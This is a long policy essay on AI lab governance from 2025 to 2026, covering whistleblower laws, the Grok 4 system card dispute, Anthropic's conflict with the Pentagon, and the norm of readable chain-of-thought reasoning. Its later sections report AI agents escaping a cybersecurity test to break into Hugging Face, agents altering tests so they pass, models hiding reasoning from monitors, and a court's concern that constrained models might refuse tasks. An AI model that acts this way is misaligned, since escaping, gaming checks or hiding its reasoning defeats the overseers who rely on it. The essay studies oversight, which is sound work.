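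The law applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Its special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most people who build models. Such incidents include a model causing deaths after its developer loses control of it.

These covered employees can report two things. The first is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.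 The law excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it offers little protection to a Google researcher worried about lawful military uses of Gemini.

They can also report violations of SB 53's own transparency rules. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so one that skips a test its framework promises breaks the law. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) had advised against recommending protection for reports about breaches of company policy that broke no law. SB 53 avoids that objection by turning some company policy into a legal duty. But a lab can still publish a vague framework, or weaken it and give its reasons within 30 days, which leaves staff less to report. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small fraction of the average Anthropic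 employee's equity when the company listed.

A covered employee may report to a manager, a colleague in a similar role with authority to investigate, California's attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter. They may not share a report with a director accused in it.

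If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, but must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other penalty. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This favours the employee, since motives are hard to establish from outside. A judge can also order the company to suspend the retaliation while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

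### A researcher who thinks a lawful release is dangerous

Suppose a researcher on a large lab's evaluation team finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The lab plans to release the model with filters that block such requests. The researcher thinks users will easily bypass them, but managers disagree. The lab has followed its published framework, and no law forbids the release.

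SB 53 should protect this researcher, whose job is to assess such risks. The researcher needs only reasonable cause to believe that the release poses a catastrophic danger, and may tell a manager, use the anonymous channel or write to the attorney general. If the lab dismissed the researcher a week later, the timing would help show that the report contributed to the dismissal.

SB 53 makes it safer to report a danger to the attorney general, but it doesn't give the attorney general the power to stop a lawful release. The office can pass the report to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies, but they might not act before the release.

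The law also doesn't protect warnings about smaller harms. If the researcher found that the model encouraged vulnerable people to harm themselves, many might die over a year without any single incident reaching the threshold. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently opposed a product launch and raised concerns about children. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. Whatever the reason, harms of the kind the executive raised would rarely count as catastrophic under SB 53.

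The threshold can also exclude serious security risks. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To meet the threshold, an employee who had foreseen this would have needed grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues thought it unclear whether existing law would have protected the employee for warning the government.

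Suppose an engineer who makes training more efficient raised the same concern about the pathogen. This engineer is not a covered employee, so SB 53 would not protect a report that the release was dangerous but lawful. California's general whistleblower law would protect a report that the lab had violated its framework, because that is lawbreaking. Labs also rely on contractors and staff at third-party evaluators such as METR for independent tests, but these people have even less protection because the new protection covers only employees.

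SB 53 also does not protect a researcher who goes to a newspaper or tells a friend at another lab. That friend might be the person best able to judge the test results, and might persuade colleagues to refuse similar work. But the lab could discipline the researcher for breaching confidentiality and perhaps sue over trade secrets. Federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. These laws are designed to bring information to the government, so they give little help to researchers at different labs who want to enforce a norm together.

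### Broader laws elsewhere

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that take effect in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. These laws add to the legal violations that staff can report. But each state's general whistleblower law matters more to our evaluation researcher, because it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. New York's whistleblower law also covers former employees and many individual contractors. Neither state's whistleblower law protects disclosures to the press.

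The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 covers contractors, former staff and job applicants. It protects reports of breaches of EU law, and releasing a model with inadequate safeguards may be such a breach, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a secure channel through which staff can report breaches. The directive also protects disclosures to the public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. A researcher in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, but probably could not rely on European employment law if an American employer retaliated.

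British law covers DeepMind's staff in London, and since 1998 it has protected workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety. It sometimes protects disclosures to journalists, and it voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. DeepMind's lifelong clause therefore could not lawfully stop employees from giving a protected warning, though it might still deter those who did not know that.

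### The federal proposal

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force retaliation claims into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues call it the most robust proposal so far, though they think it leaves gaps.

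In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The AI amendment still needed the Senate's approval and the House's agreement. If the proposal does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

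The table compares how far each law would protect the researchers in the example.

| Law | Contractors | Warnings about lawful dangers | Disclosures to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | No | Catastrophic dangers, if the employee works on such risks | No |
| New York (general law) | Many individuals | Yes | No |
| Illinois (general law) | Generally no | Yes | No |
| European Union | Yes | No, but the AI Act makes some dangers unlawful | Sometimes |
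| Britain | Some | Yes, if health or safety is at risk | Sometimes |
| Federal proposal (defence bill amendment) | Yes | Yes | No |

A federal law could also reduce protection by pre-empting SB 53. Even broad wording may miss unfamiliar risks. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that a law framed in terms of public health might not clearly cover dangers such as AI systems that are unusually good at persuasion.

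### The case for confidentiality

Companies have real reasons to restrict what staff disclose. Executives fear that employees will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, or that the company will become unmanageable if anyone who loses an internal argument can take it to the press. Disclosure could also be unsafe, since a document proving that a model can help make a pathogen might itself help someone make one.

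These are good arguments against unlimited publication, but much weaker ones against confidential reports to a regulator. SB 53 exempts whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports. The arguments also do not justify a lifetime ban on criticism, since a former employee can call a company reckless without revealing how its models work.

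Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025. Three other business groups would have dropped their opposition if legislators had amended the bill. No individual AI company openly opposed it, but it offered weaker protections than SB 1047 would have, covering fewer employees and setting a higher bar for what they could report. Sophie Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, nevertheless credited it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff their rights.

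### Whether staff know and trust the channels

Legal rights help only people who know about them and expect them to work. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors at frontier labs and concluded that a large share did not know of or understand their company's reporting system. One person quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies* found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences", short of dismissal, for using them. According to a former insider, managers automatically learned which employees had attended whistleblowing training.

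AIWI campaigns for stronger protection and gave no percentages, so its findings show that the problem exists but not how common it is. In mid-2026 it was running a larger anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff at six companies. Even without those figures, fear of subtle consequences is plausible, because a court can see that a company dismissed someone but would struggle to establish why a manager gave a researcher duller projects or left them out of meetings.

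Experience in other industries gives some reason for caution about internal reporting. AIWI cites figures showing that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. These figures describe different groups, so the relative risk of retaliation is unknown. If they described the same population, internal reporters would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the regulator. Any difference would also be partly due to companies often not knowing who has contacted a regulator.

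AIWI examined six technology whistleblowers who had spoken under their own names and found that some change at the company followed in every case. All six had tried internal channels first. But six is a very small sample, and well-known cases are the ones most likely to have had an effect. Better evidence on California should come from its attorney general, who from 2027 must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received from covered employees.

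## Staff at rival labs criticise xAI in 2025 and defend Anthropic in 2026

Whistleblower laws help people who know something the public does not, but researchers at other labs rarely have inside information, so they can respond only to what a company does openly. In July 2025, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing a model without a safety report. In early 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon, which was negotiating with their own employers at the time.

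### Grok 4 and the missing system card

A lab publishes a system card with a new model to describe how it tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. The practice grew out of model cards, short documents that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 to tell users what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, covered both bias and dangers such as help with making weapons. The norm of publishing system cards therefore appeals to both the ethics and the safety communities.

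xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" in a series of posts on X. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, Barak said that labs customarily publish these reports, and mentioned Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese lab DeepSeek by name. Barak also thought that Grok's new "companion mode" would make users more emotionally dependent on it. Samuel Marks, who did similar work at Anthropic, called the release "reckless".

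The norm of publishing a card is unusually easy to police because anyone can see when one is missing, as Grok 4's was. But without published results, outsiders could not tell whether xAI had tested the model. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said that the company had checked Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

The critics' own employers had not followed the norm strictly either. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had both released models before their system cards. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model, and in April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Marks acknowledged flaws in the other labs' practices, but said they at least tested their models and documented something. If the norm was to publish before release, several labs had broken it, but xAI stood out because it had published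 nothing for Grok 4 or for earlier versions.

### What xAI published afterwards

xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed. On 20 August, six weeks after the release, it published a card for Grok 4 along with the final version of its risk framework. It has since published cards for later models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses malicious use and loss of control, and also tests the model's capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical and biological weapons.

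The criticism may have worked, since xAI had released earlier models without cards and began publishing them soon after the protest. However, the company had other reasons to publish. It had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to produce a framework, and had missed its own May 2025 deadline. In late July it agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers to write a framework and document their tests. Grok had also praised Hitler on X the day before Grok 4 came out, and those posts attracted far more attention than the missing card.

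The criticism may have led xAI to act sooner, but it probably did little more than that. SB 53 is a better explanation for the 2026 card, because the law now requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The Grok 4.20 card refers to xAI's "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is almost exactly the statute's name for such a document.

xAI's published framework was also weak. Outsiders can shame a lab into publishing a document much more easily than they can make it run good tests. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI's main criterion for misalignment was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A model could lie in nearly half the test cases and still qualify for release. The critic also argued that MASK had almost nothing to do with misalignment that could cause a catastrophe.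 In July 2026 xAI got a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index and fell from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first with only a C+.

The episode did xAI little harm. Barak and Marks did not work for or with the company, so they had no labour or collaboration to withhold, and its customers do not seem to have minded. On 14 July, while the criticism was still fresh, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million.

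### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

A lab can show its rivals more than a system card does by letting them test its models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that o3, a reasoning model, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help simulated users with crimes such as making drugs or planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, so Anthropic's tests supplied some of the information that the card should have contained.

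OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but got more wrong. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 against some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

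The repeated version of the two-lab game requires each lab to see whether the other is keeping its safeguards, and these tests come closer to allowing that than a system card does. But the tests were voluntary, and both labs chose what to test. Neither could delay a release, because the models were already public, and either could end the other's access at any time. That same summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing. Labs with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer, and xAI did not take part.

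### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won its own Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how these two exceptions led to a national dispute.

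In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exceptions. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made things possible in surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first argument is a technical judgement that AI researchers are qualified to make, while the second depends more on values and on a view of what the law should cover.

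Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei at a meeting on 24 February 2026 that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He said the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept the terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, and also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the Pentagon would be calling Anthropic a danger to national security while treating it as essential to that security.

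Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The government had previously applied the supply chain risk label only to foreign companies.

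Nobody had accused the Pentagon of breaking the two limits, but Anthropic would have struggled to detect a violation because it could not directly see how the military used Claude. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them through the software. Researchers elsewhere could see which terms a company accepted, but not whether its customer followed them.

### The letter and the court brief

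As the deadline approached, staff at Google and OpenAI circulated an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the two uses that Anthropic had refused, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The signatories described a collective-action problem much like the two-lab game. They said the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, and argued that this would work only if the companies did not know where the others stood. They wanted the letter to provide that knowledge.

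Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 people had signed by 27 February. Nearly 900 had signed by 10 March. Nearly 100 of them worked at OpenAI, according to Hvylya, citing The Atlantic. That was at most 2.5% of OpenAI's staff, compared with the 97% who had demanded Altman's return in 2023. The other 800 or so were about 0.4% of Google's workforce. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI workers had also written to Jeff Dean to ask for the same limits on Gemini.

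Anthropic sued the government on 9 March. Within hours, staff at its two main rivals, Google and OpenAI, filed an amicus brief, a submission to inform the court from people who are not parties to the case. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counted 37 signatories, including Dean, all signing in a personal capacity. They warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI, and argued that developers' contractual restrictions are an important safeguard while the law on military AI remains undeveloped.

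Like Haas's experts, these researchers offered the state their knowledge, in this case of what AI systems can safely do. But one part of the government had already made its decision, and the researchers were asking another part to overrule it.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, wrote that OpenAI had apparently accepted the terms Anthropic had rejected. Earlier that week, when he was already negotiating with the Pentagon, Altman had said that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

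The parts of the contract that OpenAI published are somewhat more restrictive than that suggests. They allow all lawful purposes but bar OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI keeps its own safeguards. After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

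The main difference is who decides when the limits apply. Anthropic wanted to forbid lethal autonomous warfare whatever the law said, while OpenAI's term on weapons depends partly on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change.

Staff pressure may have contributed to the amendment. The number of OpenAI employees who had signed the letter rose from nearly 50 to nearly 100 around the time of the deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". But OpenAI was also losing customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. This commercial pressure might have led to the amendment even if staff had not objected.

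Google reached a classified agreement in April that also allowed use for any lawful purpose, with limits that experts thought were unenforceable. Within two months of the letter, both companies had accepted what its signatories had asked them to refuse.

In the two-lab game, a staff penalty above 1 was enough to protect a safeguard. If a government penalises a lab by 2 for keeping the safeguard, the staff penalty must exceed 3 to protect it. The protest at OpenAI and Google had to outweigh both the value of the contracts and the fear of being treated like Anthropic, which told the courts that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

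### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, dated after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. The ruling struck down Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company, and one of the two designations.

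In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. The worry had some basis, because a model can refuse a task as a result of its training, even though Anthropic could not switch Claude off inside the Pentagon's systems. The majority left it to the defence secretary to weigh such risks.

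On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees, Anthropic remains barred from military contracts.

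The rivals' staff probably had little effect on either ruling. They filed their brief in both courts, but so many others supported Anthropic in Washington, including 149 former judges, retired military officers and a group of Catholic theologians, that nobody could isolate the researchers' influence. Even a complete victory might not restore Anthropic's contracts. MeriTalk reported that Lin's ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude, and that by June the department was about two-thirds of the way through its move to other suppliers.

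### Competition, loyalty or a shared norm

A sceptic could explain both episodes without a shared norm. In 2025 xAI was competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its founder, Elon Musk, was suing OpenAI. Barak and Marks risked very little by criticising Grok, and may have helped their employers. Barak anticipated this objection. He said he was somewhat reluctant to comment on a competitor, but that "it's not about competition".

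Barak may well have been sincere, but a better test of researchers' commitment to a norm is whether they make the same complaint about their own company. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had already left OpenAI, was among those who criticised it for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. Current staff seem to have said much less in public. People notice a competitor's faults more quickly than their own, which is useful if every lab has competitors watching it. This works less well for a norm that all the labs find inconvenient, because nobody has an interest in complaining.

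Competition does less to explain the events of 2026, because Google and OpenAI stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Staff who supported Anthropic were also opposing a government that their employers wanted as a customer. But they may have had other motives. Many of the signatories had friends at Anthropic, and some presumably disliked the Trump administration. Free-speech groups and technology trade associations also filed briefs for Anthropic, so a person could oppose the blacklisting without caring about autonomous weapons. Signing the brief was also less risky for OpenAI's staff than it looked, because Altman had publicly opposed the designation too.

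The open letter is better evidence of a shared norm than the brief, because its signatories asked their own employers to accept the limits that Anthropic had set. Loyalty to friends at Anthropic would not explain that request, and competition with Anthropic would have been a reason not to make it. The request was easy to make at first, since it asked the companies to "continue to refuse" and Altman was still saying that OpenAI would. But employees were also willing to oppose a deal their own company had made. About 1,000 Google employees eventually signed the letter against Google's classified agreement, somewhat more than had signed the letter supporting Anthropic.

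The signatories shared a norm, but most were not willing to give up much to enforce it. Neither the letter nor the brief contained a threat to resign or refuse work. Kalinowski left OpenAI and Alex Turner later left Google, but nearly everyone else stayed and kept improving the models that the Pentagon had bought. Management could reasonably conclude that if it signed the contracts, it would face some embarrassment and lose a handful of staff.

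## The attempt to keep AI reasoning readable across labs, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, researchers from several rival labs jointly proposed a safety norm that came out of their own technical work. They asked developers to preserve monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, for example by reading its chain of thought. The chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering or acting. No other case comes as close to an epistemic community writing its own rule. In September 2026, OpenAI, whose chief scientist had helped propose the norm, was preparing to release a model that did more of its reasoning out of sight.

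### Why readable reasoning helps oversight

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next piece of text. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the chain of thought to the working people jot down during a hard maths problem. The model writes an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step, so a long piece of reasoning leaves a written trail.

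An AI agent told to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests may change the tests instead. An overseer who sees only the agent's actions may see an ordinary file edit, but the chain of thought may show that the agent changed the tests because repairing the program was too hard. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), the paper that proposed the norm, reported that misbehaving models often write such things openly, as in "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A second AI system can read this text while the agent works, and block the action or refer it to a person.

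On hard tasks, models have to write out their reasoning because the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, has no other way to carry a long series of steps forward. On easier tasks, they often write it out only because they tend to, and that tendency is less dependable. The text is never a complete record, and some harmful acts need little reasoning, so Korbak and colleagues recommended reading it only in addition to using other safeguards.

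The text also helps investigators after something has gone wrong. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways that OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened, Wildeford told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

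### What the 2025 paper asked for

The paper had 41 authors. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta and Amazon. Six came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, and others came from third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Yoshua Bengio was an author, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper. Some authors had authority in their companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, but the authors gave their own views and did not commit their employers to anything. None of them worked at xAI or a Chinese lab.

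Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity "fragile" because readable reasoning depends on how labs train models today. Labs increasingly reward models for correct answers, regardless of the text that led to them, and with enough of this training the text could drift away from ordinary English. A lab might also train the chain of thought itself to be short or inoffensive, which could make it a poorer guide to how the model reached its answer. Training the final answers to please people could have a similar but weaker effect, because largely the same mechanisms produce both. Researchers were also exploring models that reason in an internal numerical form, often called neuralese, and might not need to write anything down.

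The authors asked developers to work out standard tests of monitorability and, once credible tests existed, to run them regularly and publish the results, methods and limitations in their system cards. They also asked developers to consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. For instance, a company that adopted a design with unreadable reasoning might explain that decision in the system card, and one whose model became harder to read during training might go back to an earlier version.

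The request to weigh monitorability in these decisions was deliberately mild. The paper accepted that a small loss of monitorability might be justified if training the chain of thought directly made a model much better aligned, and it warned that firm commitments could rule out better safety methods. It also declined to recommend showing the reasoning to users, because that would put companies under pressure to make it look respectable. These qualifications are sensible, but a norm that only requires companies to "consider" monitorability is very hard to break.

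The proposal meets all four parts of Haas's definition. Its authors valued human oversight, agreed on which training choices threatened it, set out how to test for the damage and wanted developers to act on the results. They also avoided the disagreement over extinction that divides the wider profession. But unlike Haas's experts, more than half of them worked for the organisations they were advising.

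### The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

AI researchers had tried to establish a norm of restraint before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce propaganda and spam. It published the smallest version at once and larger ones in May, August and November. OpenAI called this staged release. It wanted to give researchers time to study misuse, and it hoped other developers would adopt the practice.

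Toby Shevlane, later the lead author of the 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks, interviewed 42 members of the AI research community about the staged release of GPT-2 and later experiments for his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. Staged release depended on coordination, because OpenAI's caution would achieve little if somebody else published an equivalent model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, soon announced a reproduction of GPT-2, but decided not to release it after discussions with OpenAI and others. Two recent Brown University graduates, who were not persuaded by the case for caution, used free cloud computing to train a copy of the largest version. They published it in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

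OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 it kept the next model, GPT-3, private and let customers use it only through an online service, which allowed OpenAI both to watch for misuse and to charge for access. This restraint lasted much longer than staged release, probably because it suited the company's business. Shevlane concluded that the scientific field offers "an insecure footing" for governing how researchers share risky work.

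A norm of readable reasoning has one advantage over staged release, which is that only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so students with free computing can't reproduce what a lab holds back. But compliance is harder to check, because few outsiders can see how a lab has designed its newest model, whereas anyone could see whether OpenAI had published GPT-2. A lab that gives up a more efficient design in 2026 may also lose customers, while OpenAI lost little by holding back GPT-2 because it had no product to sell.

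### Labs begin to measure and report

Researchers quickly developed ways to measure monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), published three months after the position paper, proposed measures of legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The method needs few resources because any capable language model can do the scoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a larger set of tests and examined how monitorability changed with different kinds of training. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, took up the subject in an *Issue Brief* in January 2026.

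In March 2026 OpenAI said that its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking's, would cover monitorability and controllability (a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request). It also restated a commitment not to train directly on reasoning text, a form of restraint that outsiders cannot verify. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in OpenAI's tests, along with code, so that other developers could use them (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). Pachocki was a co-author of the paper.

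These steps took some staff time at OpenAI but did not require it to give up a product or a method. They also served its interests, because a lab that relies on reading its agents' reasoning needs to know when that stops working.

### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model would reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development said OpenAI had used recurrent depth, also known as a looped Transformer. This design passes information through some of the model's layers repeatedly before the model writes anything, so the model can do more of its reasoning internally. It also makes a smaller, cheaper model more capable. Kahn noted that many businesses were then complaining about the cost of the most advanced AI.

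Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the release of GPT-4.1, said that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Within a day of the report, Marcus (2026) cited the 2025 paper in criticising OpenAI in *Red Alert*. Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that if OpenAI made the technique respectable, other companies might copy it and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

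Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In a hypothetical case where GPT-4 could take 100 steps in a row before writing something down, a task of 10,000 steps would require at least 100 notes, and a model with twice the depth would need at least 50. An overseer would have fewer notes to read, but the model would still have to write down a good deal of its reasoning. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

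Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and promised more details of the architecture later. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), he also warned against a race into unmonitorable AI. This is the danger that the two-lab game describes. Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, who was also alarmed by the report, had written the 2025 paper with Pachocki, so members of the same small community disagreed about whether its norm had survived.

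When OpenAI released Astra, it said the model was harder to monitor. It had also assigned people to find out why, including Tomek Korbak, who had joined the company after leading the 2025 paper with Mikita Balesni. OpenAI dismissed both of them that autumn. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote with their colleague Jasmine Wang, mentions Korbak's work on the root cause of the drop in monitorability in "Astra-class models".

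On 10 November OpenAI published some of its researchers' findings in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with Korbak and Pachocki among the authors. They studied two indirect measures of monitorability, how well a model can reason without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better initial training and some changes of architecture improved the first ability, and later stages of training could increase the second. The researchers called both measures imperfect, but concluded that models' chains of thought would become harder to monitor as the models became more intelligent. UK AISI's own tests pointed in the same direction. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported on 2 December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening,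 some faster than the institute had expected.

### Why OpenAI reported more than it held back

The table sets OpenAI's record against the three requests of 2025.

| What the paper asked developers to do | How the authors qualified it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Devise standard tests of monitorability | No deadline | Built a set of tests and released most of the data |
| Publish the results in system cards | Once credible tests exist | Promised regular results, and said on release that Astra was harder to monitor |
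| Weigh monitorability when training and releasing models | Developers should "consider" it alongside other evidence | Used recurrent depth to a limited extent, and released Astra |

OpenAI met much of its duty to report, and its November study gave far more detail than a line in a system card. But the public first learned of Astra's architecture from a leak. Other labs seem to have published less. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) asked all of them to publish one of the relationships that OpenAI had already published.

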